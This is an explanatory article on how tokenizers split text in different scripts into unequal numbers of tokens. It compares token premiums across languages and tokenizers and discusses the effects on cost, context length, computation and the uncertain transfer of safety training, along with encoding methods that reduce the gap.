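# Unequal tokenization across scripts: effects on safety training and interpretability

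## Scripts, tokens and positions

A large language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text before the model runs. The number of tokens depends a good deal on the script, or writing system. *Languages are Modalities* (Agarwal and Gupta, 2025) gives an example from Khmer, the national language of Cambodia. Under the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the same Khmer sentence takes 35 tokens in Latin letters and 104 in Khmer script. Its English translation takes 16.

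That gap matters for two areas of AI safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and it is unclear whether the training still works when a request is split into six times as many tokens. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, often measure at a single token, such as the last token of a word. If the word is split into ten tokens, some of them smaller than a letter, it is unclear which token to measure at, or whether the result is comparable with the English one.

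### Characters and bytes

The Khmer sentence averages 1.7 tokens per character, so many of its tokens must hold less than a whole character. A token can hold part of a character because computers store characters as numbers and numbers as bytes. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, assigns each character a number called a code point. The letter A is U+0041 (the digits are hexadecimal), and the Khmer letter ក is U+1780. Unicode has 1,114,112 code points, but a byte has only 256 possible values, so most characters need several bytes.

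UTF-8, the usual way of turning code points into bytes, uses one to four bytes per character. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* specifies one byte for each of the 128 ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation), three for characters from U+0800 to U+FFFF, and four for anything higher. Characters between ASCII and U+0800 take two. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) lists two bytes per character for Cyrillic, Arabic and Hebrew, and three for Devanagari, Thai and Chinese. Khmer characters also take three, so ក becomes the bytes E1 9E 80, while A is the single byte 41. Part of the extra length comes from the eight bits, out of 24 in a three-byte character, that only mark where the character begins and continues.

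Scripts also differ in which sounds they record. In the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms*, an alphabet indicates both consonants and vowels, as Latin and Cyrillic do, while an abjad indicates only consonants. Comrie's *Writing Systems* gives the example of the Hebrew spelling p-h, which can be read as *po* ("here") or *pe* ("mouth"). Hebrew and Arabic have optional vowel marks, but modern prose mostly omits them. An abugida gives each consonant letter a built-in vowel and shows any other vowel with a mark on that consonant. Most scripts of India are abugidas, and so are Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Ethiopic. Chinese fits none of these types because its characters stand for units of meaning. A script's type can also change with the language. Arabic script works as an abjad for Arabic but as an alphabet for Uyghur and Kurdish, whose spelling includes all the vowels.

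Abugidas deserve the most attention here because Unicode gives each vowel mark its own code point and does not count it as a letter. The word नेपाली ("Nepali") looks like three units on the page but has six code points, three of which are marks (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026, *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*). Each code point takes three bytes, so the word takes 18 bytes, compared with six for "nepali" in Latin letters. Some tokenizers also split text before tokenizing it, a step called pre-tokenization, using a rule that matches only letters, which breaks such a word at every mark.

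### Building a vocabulary

A tokenizer works from a fixed list of pieces, its vocabulary. Most developers build the list with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data and machine-translation researchers adopted in 2016. BPE starts from the smallest units, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats.

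For example, suppose the sample contains *the* five times, *then* three times, *hen* twice, *ten* once, and the Russian word *кот* ("cat") once. For simplicity, we start from characters and count pairs only inside words. The pair h + e occurs ten times (five in *the*, three in *then*, two in *hen*), t + h eight times, and e + n six times. The algorithm therefore merges h + e first, then counts the pairs again.

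| Step | the (×5) | then (×3) | hen (×2) | ten (×1) | кот (×1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | t h e | t h e n | h e n | t e n | к о т |
| Merge h + e (10 times) | t he | t he n | he n | t e n | к о т |
| Merge t + he (8 times) | the | the n | he n | t e n | к о т |
| Merge the + n (3 times) | the | then | he n | t e n | к о т |

Three merges reduce the sample from 39 tokens to 18, and the whole reduction comes from the common words. *Кот* is still split into single characters, and so is *ten*, which uses the same letters as its neighbours but occurs only once. The script itself has made no difference at this stage. BPE merges the most frequent pairs first, so words in a script that is rare in the sample stay split because the words themselves are rare there.

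A real run continues for tens or hundreds of thousands of merges, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen. The vocabulary of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, has about 200,000 entries, and that of Llama 3 about 128,000. The list is then fixed. The tokenizer handles new text by applying the learned merges in the order it learned them. The model holds one learned vector for each entry, so changing the vocabulary later means changing the model too. Two other methods, WordPiece and Unigram, select pieces by likelihood instead of raw counts, but they also rely on the statistics of a sample. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that in all three methods frequent forms dominate, and low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, are tokenized poorly.

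The toy vocabulary cannot encode *them*, because the sample has no letter m. Byte-level BPE, the version in most current tokenizers, avoids this problem by starting from the 256 possible bytes instead of from characters. It can encode any text in any script, and where no merge applies, it falls back to one token per byte. The token count then depends on how many bytes the script uses per letter. Without merges, *ten* is three tokens, *кот* is six, and a three-letter string in Khmer script is nine. For some languages, this fallback is common. Kim and Jung trained a tokenizer with a compact vocabulary of 16,000 entries on text in 101 languages, then counted tokens in matching translations. English averaged about 35 tokens per sentence. Seven languages in the Tibetan, Myanmar, Ol Chiki and Tifinagh scripts, all three-byte scripts with little training data, averaged about 309.

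### From tokens to positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of positions, one per token. The English sentence from the opening takes up 16 positions, and the Khmer one takes up 104. At each position the model keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates.

Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, and each of its hidden states is a vector of 2,048 numbers. The model first looks up a vector for each input token, which is the hidden state at layer 0. Each layer then updates the hidden states in two steps. The first, attention, is the only step that moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value for every position, which are vectors derived from the hidden state there. It scores the query at each position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights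 that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the hidden state. The second step transforms each position's hidden state separately. In total, the model computes 272 hidden states for the English sentence (17 for each token, counting layer 0) and 1,768 for the Khmer sentence.

Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at a word's first fragment contains no information from the fragments that follow. A one-token word is available in full at its position from layer 0, but when a word is split into six tokens, only the last of those positions has access to all of it. The model then needs some layers to combine the pieces, a process researchers call detokenization.

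To predict the next token, the model compares the final hidden state at the last position with the vector of every vocabulary entry. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) describes this step in Llama 3.2 1B as multiplying the hidden state by the same table of vectors that supplied layer 0. This gives one score per entry, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. A program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Fragmentation therefore affects the output too, because a reply in Khmer script may need several correct predictions in a row to produce one letter.

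### Pretraining, safety training and refusals

A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining. Developers run it over a huge body of text, and at every position it predicts the next token. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this penalty. This process doesn't reward good conduct, so a model fresh from pretraining responds to a request for weapon-making instructions with whatever text would plausibly follow.

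Safety training comes afterwards. In the simplest version, developers collect prompts with suitable responses, including harmful prompts with responses that decline them (refusals), and continue training the model on these examples with the same next-token penalty. A refusal may be a flat no or an explanation with a safer alternative. Researchers commonly measure safety as the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. They also count refusals of harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

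The other common form uses a reward model, a second network that scores responses. People, or another AI system, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. The reward model learns from many such pairs to give the preferred response a higher score. Its penalty for each pair is −log σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the score of the preferred response, *b* is the score of the other, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then generates responses, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce ones that score well.

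Neither method has a step that transfers what the model learns in one language to another. If most of the examples are in English, a refusal in Khmer depends on the Khmer request producing hidden states similar enough to those of an English request to trigger the same behaviour. Fragmentation could plausibly reduce that similarity, but so could a shortage of Khmer text in pretraining, regardless of the tokenizer. A reward model usually takes tokens as input too, so its scores for Khmer responses could be unreliable for either reason.

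### Script, language and amount of data

"Non-Latin", "low-resource" and "heavily fragmented" are distinct properties. They overlap a lot, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. Scripts and languages do not match one to one. Hundreds of languages use the Latin script, essentially only Korean uses Hangul, and Japanese mixes several scripts in ordinary prose. The Unicode Consortium's *Supported Scripts* lists 172 scripts as of 2025.

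People write Kashmiri in both Arabic and Devanagari script, and the number of tokens it takes can depend heavily on the script. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measures the token premium across the languages of India, which is the number of tokens in a language's version of 2,009 sentences divided by the number in the English version. With the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, Kashmiri has a premium of 1.74 in Devanagari and 7.25 in Arabic script.

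Languages written in Latin script can also need many tokens. Mizo, a language of north-east India with little text on the web, uses Latin letters but needs 1.81 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, compared with 1.57 times for Hindi, which uses Devanagari. Yoruba, also in Latin script, needs between 1.7 and 3.1 tokens per word (a measure called fertility) across the eleven tokenizers in *The African Language Tax* (2026), compared with about 1.2 for English.

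A language can also have plenty of text and still be split into many more tokens than English. Chinese is a high-resource language, yet Churchill and Skiena found that it takes 3.19 times as many tokens as English on GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, and 1.26 times as many on GPT-4o's. In counts by Arimbur and colleagues, Hindi went from 4.78 times as many on GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.57 on GPT-4o's. The sentences were the same each time, but OpenAI had changed the tokenizer. Resource labels are also loose. Churchill and Skiena call Hindi lower-resource, which is fair if the comparison is with English. The label seems odd when Santali is included, since it is a much smaller Indian language and takes 13.7 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer when written in its own script, Ol Chiki.

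When a test finds a model less safe in Khmer than in English, the two languages differ in script and amount of training data as well. Writing the Khmer in Latin letters keeps the language the same, but probably also introduces spellings that were rare in the model's training data. The cleanest comparison uses the same model and the same string of characters, and changes only where the tokenizer splits the string.

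## How many more tokens some scripts need, and what that costs

The Khmer sentence from the opening takes 104 tokens. Whether that is a lot depends on what the count is divided by. Researchers have used the number of words, characters or bytes, or the number of tokens in an English translation, and the ranking of languages can change with the choice.

### Four measures

For a given text, let T be the number of tokens, W the number of words, C the number of characters (Unicode code points) and B the number of UTF-8 bytes.

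- Fertility is T / W. At a fertility of 1, every word is a single token.
- The token premium is T(language) / T(English) for matching translations.
- Tokens per character is T / C. If it is above 1, some characters take more than one token.
- Bytes per token is B / T, a measure of compression. Here a higher number means less fragmentation.

Fertility is convenient because it needs no translations, but it requires counting words. Thai, Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Chinese are written without spaces between words. Splitting at spaces would count a whole phrase as one word, so the word count W depends on a separate program that guesses where words end. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) avoided fertility in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* partly because many of the languages they studied have no such program.

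Even languages that put spaces between words fit different amounts of meaning into a word. The premium is therefore the ratio of the two languages' fertilities multiplied by the ratio of their word counts for the same text. Arimbur and colleagues provide these numbers for 13,732 social media posts in Hinglish (Hindi typed in Latin letters, often mixed with English) and their human translations into English. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, the Hinglish posts average 1.61 tokens per word and the English ones 1.36, a difference of 18%. The Hinglish posts also contain 8% more words, so the premium is 1.18 × 1.08, or about 1.28. Finnish needs fewer words than English, since one word can replace three English ones (*talossani* means "in my house"), so fertility alone overstates the premium.

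Token counts per character and per byte are misleading for a different reason. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compares the lengths of the same text in different languages, measured in tokens, characters and bytes. The text comes from FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences translated by humans into 200 languages. The first three columns below come from the paper's counts for GPT-4's tokenizer, scaled so that English is 1. The last two columns are the first column divided by the second and by the third.

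| Language | Tokens (premium) | Characters | Bytes | Tokens per character | Tokens per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.64 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.91 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Bulgarian | 2.64 | 1.04 | 1.89 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Arabic | 3.04 | 0.88 | 1.60 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Burmese | 11.70 | 1.24 | 3.51 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| Shan | 15.05 | 1.42 | 3.94 | 10.6 | 3.8 |

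Per character, Chinese needs nearly six times as many tokens as English and far more than Arabic. For the same content, it needs less than twice as many as English and far fewer than Arabic, because one Han character carries about as much content as three Latin letters. Counting tokens per byte is also misleading. By that measure, Bulgarian looks no worse than Italian, and Burmese appears to need 3.3 times as many tokens as English, though it needs almost 12 times as many for the same content. A token that holds a single Burmese letter contains three bytes, the same as a token that holds the English word *the*.

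The premium is the right measure of cost. Tokens per character is still useful for checking whether the tokenizer splits individual letters, which matters to anyone who wants to read a model's hidden states letter by letter or word by word.

The premium compares a tokenizer's count for a language with its own count for English, so a tokenizer that uses too many tokens for English looks fairer than it is. Sarvam-1 has a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi, but it needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for the same English sentences. Measured against GPT-4o's English count, Arimbur and colleagues put its Marathi at 1.25. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) reports a larger case in the tokenizer that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 share. That tokenizer's French premium of 1.45 is ordinary, but it splits an English news collection into 84,000 tokens, while other current tokenizers produce 52,000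 to 54,000. Prices per token are therefore a poor guide to which provider is cheaper for a given document.

Averaging the ratios for individual texts can also mislead. Suppose a short phrase takes 2 tokens in English and 10 in Khmer, and a long passage takes 40 and 80. The average of the two ratios is 3.5, but the total is 90 tokens against 42, a ratio of 2.1. Users pay for the total. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, also uses totals for its compression measure, to avoid giving short texts too much weight.

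### Which gaps have narrowed

In 2023 counts by Petrov and colleagues, Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed the most tokens, 15 times as many as English. One Shan word for "you" consists of a consonant and three marks and takes nine tokens, while the English word takes one. Portuguese was closest to English on GPT-4's tokenizer but still needed about 50% more tokens.

Ahia and colleagues found that ChatGPT's tokenizer needs up to five times as many tokens for languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, as for Latin-script languages. Arimbur and colleagues, using the same tokenizer, counted 8.3 times as many tokens for Telugu as for English. The different baselines probably explain most of the difference, since Latin-script languages as a group need many more tokens than English. Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025), in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, counted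 an average of 50 tokens per sentence for Latin-script languages and roughly 26 for English. They report that Myanmar script, at 357 tokens per sentence, needs nearly seven times as many tokens as the most efficient scripts, but that is between 13 and 14 times as many as English.

Arimbur and colleagues report the drop in Hindi's premium from GPT-4's tokenizer to GPT-4o's in a comparison that also covers the tokenizers of DeepSeek-V3 and Sarvam-30B, a model from an Indian developer.

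| Language (script) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Telugu (Telugu) | 8.32 | 1.94 | 3.77 | 1.46 |
| Malayalam (Malayalam) | 8.94 | 1.95 | 4.41 | 1.62 |
| Punjabi (Gurmukhi) | 7.92 | 2.62 | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |
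| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |

Token counts for the larger Indian languages fell sharply relative to English. Malayalam went from nearly nine times as many tokens as English to just under twice as many. Odia improved but still takes almost three times as many tokens as Bengali, and Santali got slightly worse. Sarvam-30B gets the ratio for Santali's Ol Chiki script down to 1.81, so the script itself does not require a high token count.

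Some developers have barely reduced the gap in token counts between languages. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) counted tokens for 111 languages with the tokenizer of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Odia takes about ten times as many tokens as English, although the Odia and English versions of the text have similar numbers of characters, and Hindi takes over four times as many. For the previous generation, Qwen2.5, Arimbur and colleagues report 9.7 times as many for Odia and 4.4 for Hindi.

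Mehta and colleagues also sorted the languages by resource level and found that script predicts the token ratio better. They class Hindi as high-resource, but its ratio is far worse than those of many Latin-script languages with less data. Official support does not reliably predict the ratio either. Alibaba lists Odia and Burmese as supported languages, yet Qwen3's tokenizer fragments them much more than Māori and Amharic, which Alibaba does not list. A safety test that covers only a model's supported languages can therefore include some of the most fragmented text.

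Serval compared current tokenizers on another set of translations, 1,997 sentences from English news. These are some of the premiums:

| Language | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 2.22 | 2.27 |
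| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |

Mistral's tokenizer has the lowest premium in the table for French and Arabic and by far the highest for Khmer, so it makes little sense to call a tokenizer "multilingual" without saying for which languages. The opening example, which takes 6.5 times as many tokens as English on a Llama 3 model, is below the Khmer average.

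Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) found a similar result for Khmer with a different method in *M-GATE*, a language-proficiency benchmark. They sent each provider sentences by professional linguists in 30 languages and divided the number of characters by the number of tokens the provider reported. With Google's tokenizer, Khmer needs 2.2 times as many tokens per character as English, and Tigrinya, Google's worst language, needs 3.4 times as many. With the tokenizers of Mistral and NVIDIA, these languages need 10 to 13 times as many. If the price per token is equal, the same Khmer text can therefore cost about six times as much with one provider as with another. Serval's translations give almost the same ratio between Mistral and Google's Gemma 3 (14.32 / 2.43 = 5.9).

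Burkert and colleagues point out that these figures need more care when comparing languages, because their sentences are not translations of each other. They report that languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Korean need 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English. If that range holds for Chinese, which needs about 0.34 characters for each English one, the same content would take 0.9 to 1.6 times as many tokens in Chinese as in English, close to the premiums Serval measured directly.

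A new model may keep an old tokenizer. Serval found that recent Mistral models give the same token counts as the 2024 tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues compared DeepSeek's V4 files with V3's and found the same vocabulary and merges. OpenAI's token-counting library assigns GPT-5 the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. A 2026 model can therefore be much better at Khmer than its predecessor while its tokenizer still splits Khmer into the same small pieces.

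Token counts per word also differ widely among well-documented European languages. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, with six tokenizers on parallel text. English averages 1.23, Spanish 1.46, German 1.76, Polish 2.25 and Finnish 2.99. Greek (3.09) and Maltese (3.10) have the highest averages, and of those two only Greek has its own script. Ukrainian, at 2.66, is higher than every other Slavic language in the sample, including Bulgarian (2.33), which also uses Cyrillic. Part of the spread reflects how much a single word expresses in each language.

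Token counts vary more across tokenizers for Greek than for Maltese, which their averages don't show. Greek ranges from 2.29 tokens per word with Llama 4 Maverick to 5.73 with Qwen3, while Maltese stays between 2.61 and 3.39. In the two tables above, Mizo and Tahitian, which also use Latin letters, vary as little as Maltese, while Hindi and Khmer vary widely. It seems that tokenizers can handle a non-Latin script very efficiently or very inefficiently, while a small language in Latin letters gets a moderate penalty from nearly all of them. The recent improvements have mostly gone to non-Latin scripts with many readers.

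Ovcharov also found that six tokenizers ranked in the same order on Ukrainian news and Ukrainian Wikipedia, though all six used more tokens per word on Wikipedia. One set of sentences is probably enough to show which tokenizer suits a language, but not to predict the exact cost.

French regional languages need more tokens than standard French. Serval counted tokens in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found premiums of roughly 1.6 to 3.3 for languages such as Occitan, Breton, Corsican, Walloon and Tahitian, with Breton and Corsican at about 2. These figures come from one document of about 1,750 English words. Standard French has a premium of 1.31 to 1.58 on the larger news collection. The French versions contain 1.18 times as many characters as the English, and each character takes between 1.11 and 1.33 times as many tokens. Even a tokenizer that used the same number of tokens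 per character in both languages would probably leave some premium, because the French translations are longer.

### Price and usable context

Most providers charge per token, so at a fixed price per token the bill rises in proportion to the number of tokens. Arimbur and colleagues calculated the cost of a hypothetical customer-support bot on GPT-4o that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. At list prices from November 2026, the English chats cost $200 a month for input and $400 for output. The $600 total rises to about $940 in Hindi, $1,090 in Marathi and $3,000 in Odia.

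The real difference may be smaller if the bot's standing instructions are in English, because that part costs the same for every user. The choice of model can matter more than the language. On Sarvam 105B the same bot would cost about $54 a month in Odia, less than a tenth of what it costs in English on GPT-4o, though this ignores answer quality. Ahia and colleagues studied the cost of real tasks and found that summarizing news articles in Telugu or Amharic cost up to four times as much as in English. Their instructions were all in English, which would have lowered the ratio.

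In long conversations, the cost gap between languages can exceed the token premium, because many chat programs resend the whole history with every message and some providers charge more per token above a certain length. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation that grows by 5,000 English tokens per turn, with a French premium of 1.41. The French version crosses the threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41, so from turn 29 to turn 40 each turn costs 2.8 times as much in French. At a premium of 10, the conversation would cross the threshold at turn 5, and each turn from there to turn 40 would cost 20 times as much as in English.

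The premium also reduces how much text fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. If the premium is *P*, a window of *W* tokens holds as much content as *W* / *P* tokens of English. At a premium of 10, a window of 200,000 tokens holds what 20,000 tokens hold in English. If the first *s* tokens are fixed instructions in English, the user has room for the equivalent of (*W* − *s*) / *P* English tokens. A program that drops the oldest messages when the window fills up will drop them much earlier in the conversation.

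In 2023, ChatGPT could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its reply. Ahia and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt improved results for most languages, but for most of the Telugu and Amharic news articles, not even one example would fit. Today's context windows are long enough for such examples. Scripts that need more tokens still fit proportionally less text in the window, which matters for long documents and for agents that keep a long record of their own work.

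Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, examined a more specific use, Python tutoring for beginners. They wrote 120 items in English, from short error messages to explanations with code, and translated them into Bengali, Hindi, Arabic, Tamil and Yoruba. Speakers of Bengali and Hindi checked those two versions. The other three are machine translations that the researchers inspected only for obvious faults. They divided the token count of each translated item by that of the English original, then averaged the ratios.

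On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English, Hindi 1.72, Tamil 2.09 and Yoruba 2.37. A 128,000-token window therefore holds about as much text as 82,000 English tokens if the text is in Bengali, and 54,000 if it is in Yoruba. Yoruba has the highest ratio even though it uses Latin letters. Its tone marks and the dots under some letters may be the reason, but the Yoruba text is also one of the machine translations, which may affect the count. The Bengali version costs only seven cents more per thousand requests than the English one, because the items are short, averaging about 50 tokens in English.

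Technical text also makes the gap look smaller. The translations keep Python names such as TypeError in English, and these take the same number of tokens in every language. When Roy and colleagues kept only the items that are at least 75% Bengali script, the ratio rose from 1.50 to 1.79 for the longest items and from 1.65 to 2.11 for the short phrases. Safety tests whose prompts contain a lot of code or English terms would probably also underestimate how fragmented ordinary text in the language is.

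Bengali reaches about 4.5 on the other two tokenizers in the audit, those of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Roy and colleagues conclude that learners who avoid fees by running a model on their own computer face heavier fragmentation. That is true of these two models but not of downloadable models in general. Gemma 3, which is also downloadable, has a lower Hindi premium than GPT-4o in Serval's table.

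### Generation time and attention

A model generates one token per run, so a reply with ten times as many tokens needs ten times as many runs. At 100 tokens a second, a 300-token English answer takes 3 seconds, and the same answer in a language with a premium of 10 takes 30. Reading the prompt is faster because the model can process its tokens in parallel, but a prompt with more tokens still takes longer. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, a 2019 model that reads text without generating any, and found that some languages took twice as long as English for the same content.

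The computation required for attention grows faster than the token count. Attention scores each token against itself and every earlier token, so *n* tokens require *n*(*n* + 1)/2 scores. The 16-token English sentence from the opening requires 136 scores, and the 104-token Khmer version requires 5,460. The Khmer version has 6.5 times as many tokens but requires about 40 times as many scores, close to the square of 6.5.

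The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the token count. If scoring pairs makes up a share *s* of the work for the English text, the total work for the other language, with a premium of P, is about (1 − *s*)P + *s*P² times as large. For a premium of 10, that is 10.9 times with a share of 1% and 28 times with a share of 20%, which only a long text would reach. Serval estimates that attention alone takes 1.85 to 2.5 times as much computation for French premiums of 1.36 to 1.58. It warns against using that range to estimate delay or energy use, because some models attend only to nearby tokens and programs can store and reuse earlier results.

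Dixit and Dixit (2026), in *The Script Tax*, tried to measure the whole effect by changing only the spelling. They converted sentences from one orthography to another and ran both versions through mBERT and XLM-R, two older multilingual models that fill in hidden words. One spelling averaged 2.10 to 2.35 tokens per word and the other 6.73 to 6.85. On the same hardware, the models processed about 3.8 sentences per second in the first spelling and 0.23 in the second, which is 16.5 times slower.

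The 16.5-fold slowdown is too large for attention to explain. Dixit and Dixit report that length increases about 3.4 times, although their averages give between 2.9 and 3.3. Even if all of the computation grew with the square of the length, a 3.4-fold increase would slow it by a factor of only 11.6. Something else in the set-up, perhaps memory limits, must have added to the slowdown, so the 16.5 figure shouldn't be applied to other models.

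Dixit and Dixit also measured how well the models predict the text. They used bits per character, which is the average loss on hidden tokens, converted to bits, times the number of hidden tokens and divided by the number of characters. The average loss per token is misleading here because a fragment can be easy to guess from its neighbours even when the whole word is not. On this measure, the models predicted the same sentences less well in the more fragmented spelling, with bits per character rising from 8.06 to 9.65 for mBERT (20%) and from 12.19 to 17.94 for XLM-R (47%).

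How much of that comes from the tokenizer is unclear. When Dixit and Dixit converted sentences to the other orthography and back, the result differed from the original by 31 edits per 100 characters. They take this as evidence that conversion errors do not dominate, but with a difference that large, the converted text could contain many odd spellings that the models had rarely seen. They also do not name the two orthographies, so readers cannot judge how common each was in the training data or whether one needs more characters than the other.

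Arimbur and colleagues had better pairs, though they only counted tokens. Native speakers of 12 South Asian languages had rewritten about 10,000 Wikipedia strings per language in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version needs 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens as the native script. With GPT-4o's, the two token counts are within 10% of each other for most of the languages. With Sarvam-1's, the Latin version needs 1.55 to 1.86 times as many tokens for nine of the languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. Writing Hindi in Latin letters therefore reduces fragmentation with GPT-4's tokenizer and increases it with Sarvam-1's, so an experiment that changes the script to vary fragmentation has to count tokens with the tokenizer of the model it tests.

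## Why some scripts are split into more pieces, and what reduces it

Santali's premium is 13.7 with GPT-4o's tokenizer but 1.81 with Sarvam-30B's, which suggests that most of the gap comes from how developers build tokenizers. Developers choose how to encode characters as bytes, where to split the text before BPE runs, and which text to train BPE on. A smaller part comes from the languages themselves and remains even when each language has its own tokenizer.

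### Bytes per character

UTF-8 gives its one-byte codes to ASCII because that older standard came first, as *MYTE* (2024) explains. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, call the resulting gap between languages the byte premium: the number of bytes a text takes in one language divided by the number its translation takes in another, usually English. It is the product of two ratios:

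byte premium = (characters in the language / characters in English) × (bytes per character in the language / bytes per character in English)

In the FLORES-200 counts given earlier, Burmese uses 1.24 times as many characters as English and 2.83 times as many bytes per character, which gives a premium of 3.51. Chinese uses about 2.7 times as many bytes per character as English but only 0.34 times as many characters, so its premium is 0.93.

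Arnett and colleagues calculated byte premiums for 1,155 languages and found values from below 0.75 to over 5. Their figure for Burmese is 5.10, well above 3.51. They used a different collection of translations and averaged the ratios of individual text pairs instead of taking the ratio of the totals, so 3.51 is probably closer to the ratio for a long document.

Much of the extra length is predictable. Compressing the files with gzip, a standard compression program, reduced a premium of 4.0 to roughly 1.7. In Tamil, for example, every letter starts with the same byte, so a third of the bytes in a word add no information.

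Byte premiums matter most for byte-level models. These read one byte per position, so a language's token premium equals its byte premium. Shan therefore takes 3.9 times as many positions as English. That is far below the 15 times it takes with GPT-4's tokenizer, but more training text can't reduce it. In a BPE tokenizer, the number of bytes matters only where the tokenizer has no merges to combine them.

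One way to reduce the splitting is to store text in UTF-16, another Unicode encoding. It needs only two bytes for a character that takes three in UTF-8, because it leaves out the eight marker bits. But it also needs two bytes for each ASCII character, which takes one in UTF-8. When Kim and Jung trained a BPE tokenizer with 32,000 entries on UTF-16 text, English text went from 31 to 41 tokens per sentence.

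They therefore combined UTF-8 and UTF-16. Characters that take one or two bytes in UTF-8 stay in UTF-8, and the rest are encoded in UTF-16. The tokenizer starts from 512 symbols instead of 256, with a separate set for each encoding, so a decoder can always determine which encoding a symbol belongs to.

For byte-level models, this routing shortens the input by 29% to 33% in all 39 FLORES-200 languages written mostly in three-byte characters, and it doesn't lengthen the input in any language. A context window then holds 1.4 to 1.5 times as much text in those 39 languages.

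With BPE on top, the benefit of routing depends on how much of a script the merges already cover. At 32,000 vocabulary entries, Santali drops from 341 tokens per sentence to 223 and Tibetan from 337 to 287, while English barely changes. Kim and Jung measure inequality across all languages with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens and approaches 1 as the counts become more unequal. Routing lowers it by 9.4% at 32,000 entries but by only 1.9% at 256,000. When the training text imitates the language mix of commercial tokenizers, the reduction is 5.5% to 10% at 128,000 to 200,000 entries. Models trained with and without routing predicted text about equally well.

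*MYTE* gives short codes to morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, so it needs a list of morphemes for each language. In Kim and Jung's comparison of byte-level inputs, the Gini coefficient is 0.208 for plain UTF-8, 0.150 for routing, 0.118 for *MYTE*, and 0.093 for routing and *MYTE* together.

Shorter encodings produce better models in some languages but not in others. *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (Jang, Arnett and Blevins, 2026) compared 16 encodings by training small models on Chinese, Korean, Tamil and Georgian, which all have three-byte characters. Shorter encodings gave significantly better results for Chinese and Korean. For Tamil and Georgian, all encodings performed about the same, even when one made the text seven or eight times as long as another. The researchers suggest that compression helps when single characters carry meaning, as Chinese characters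 do, and matters little otherwise.

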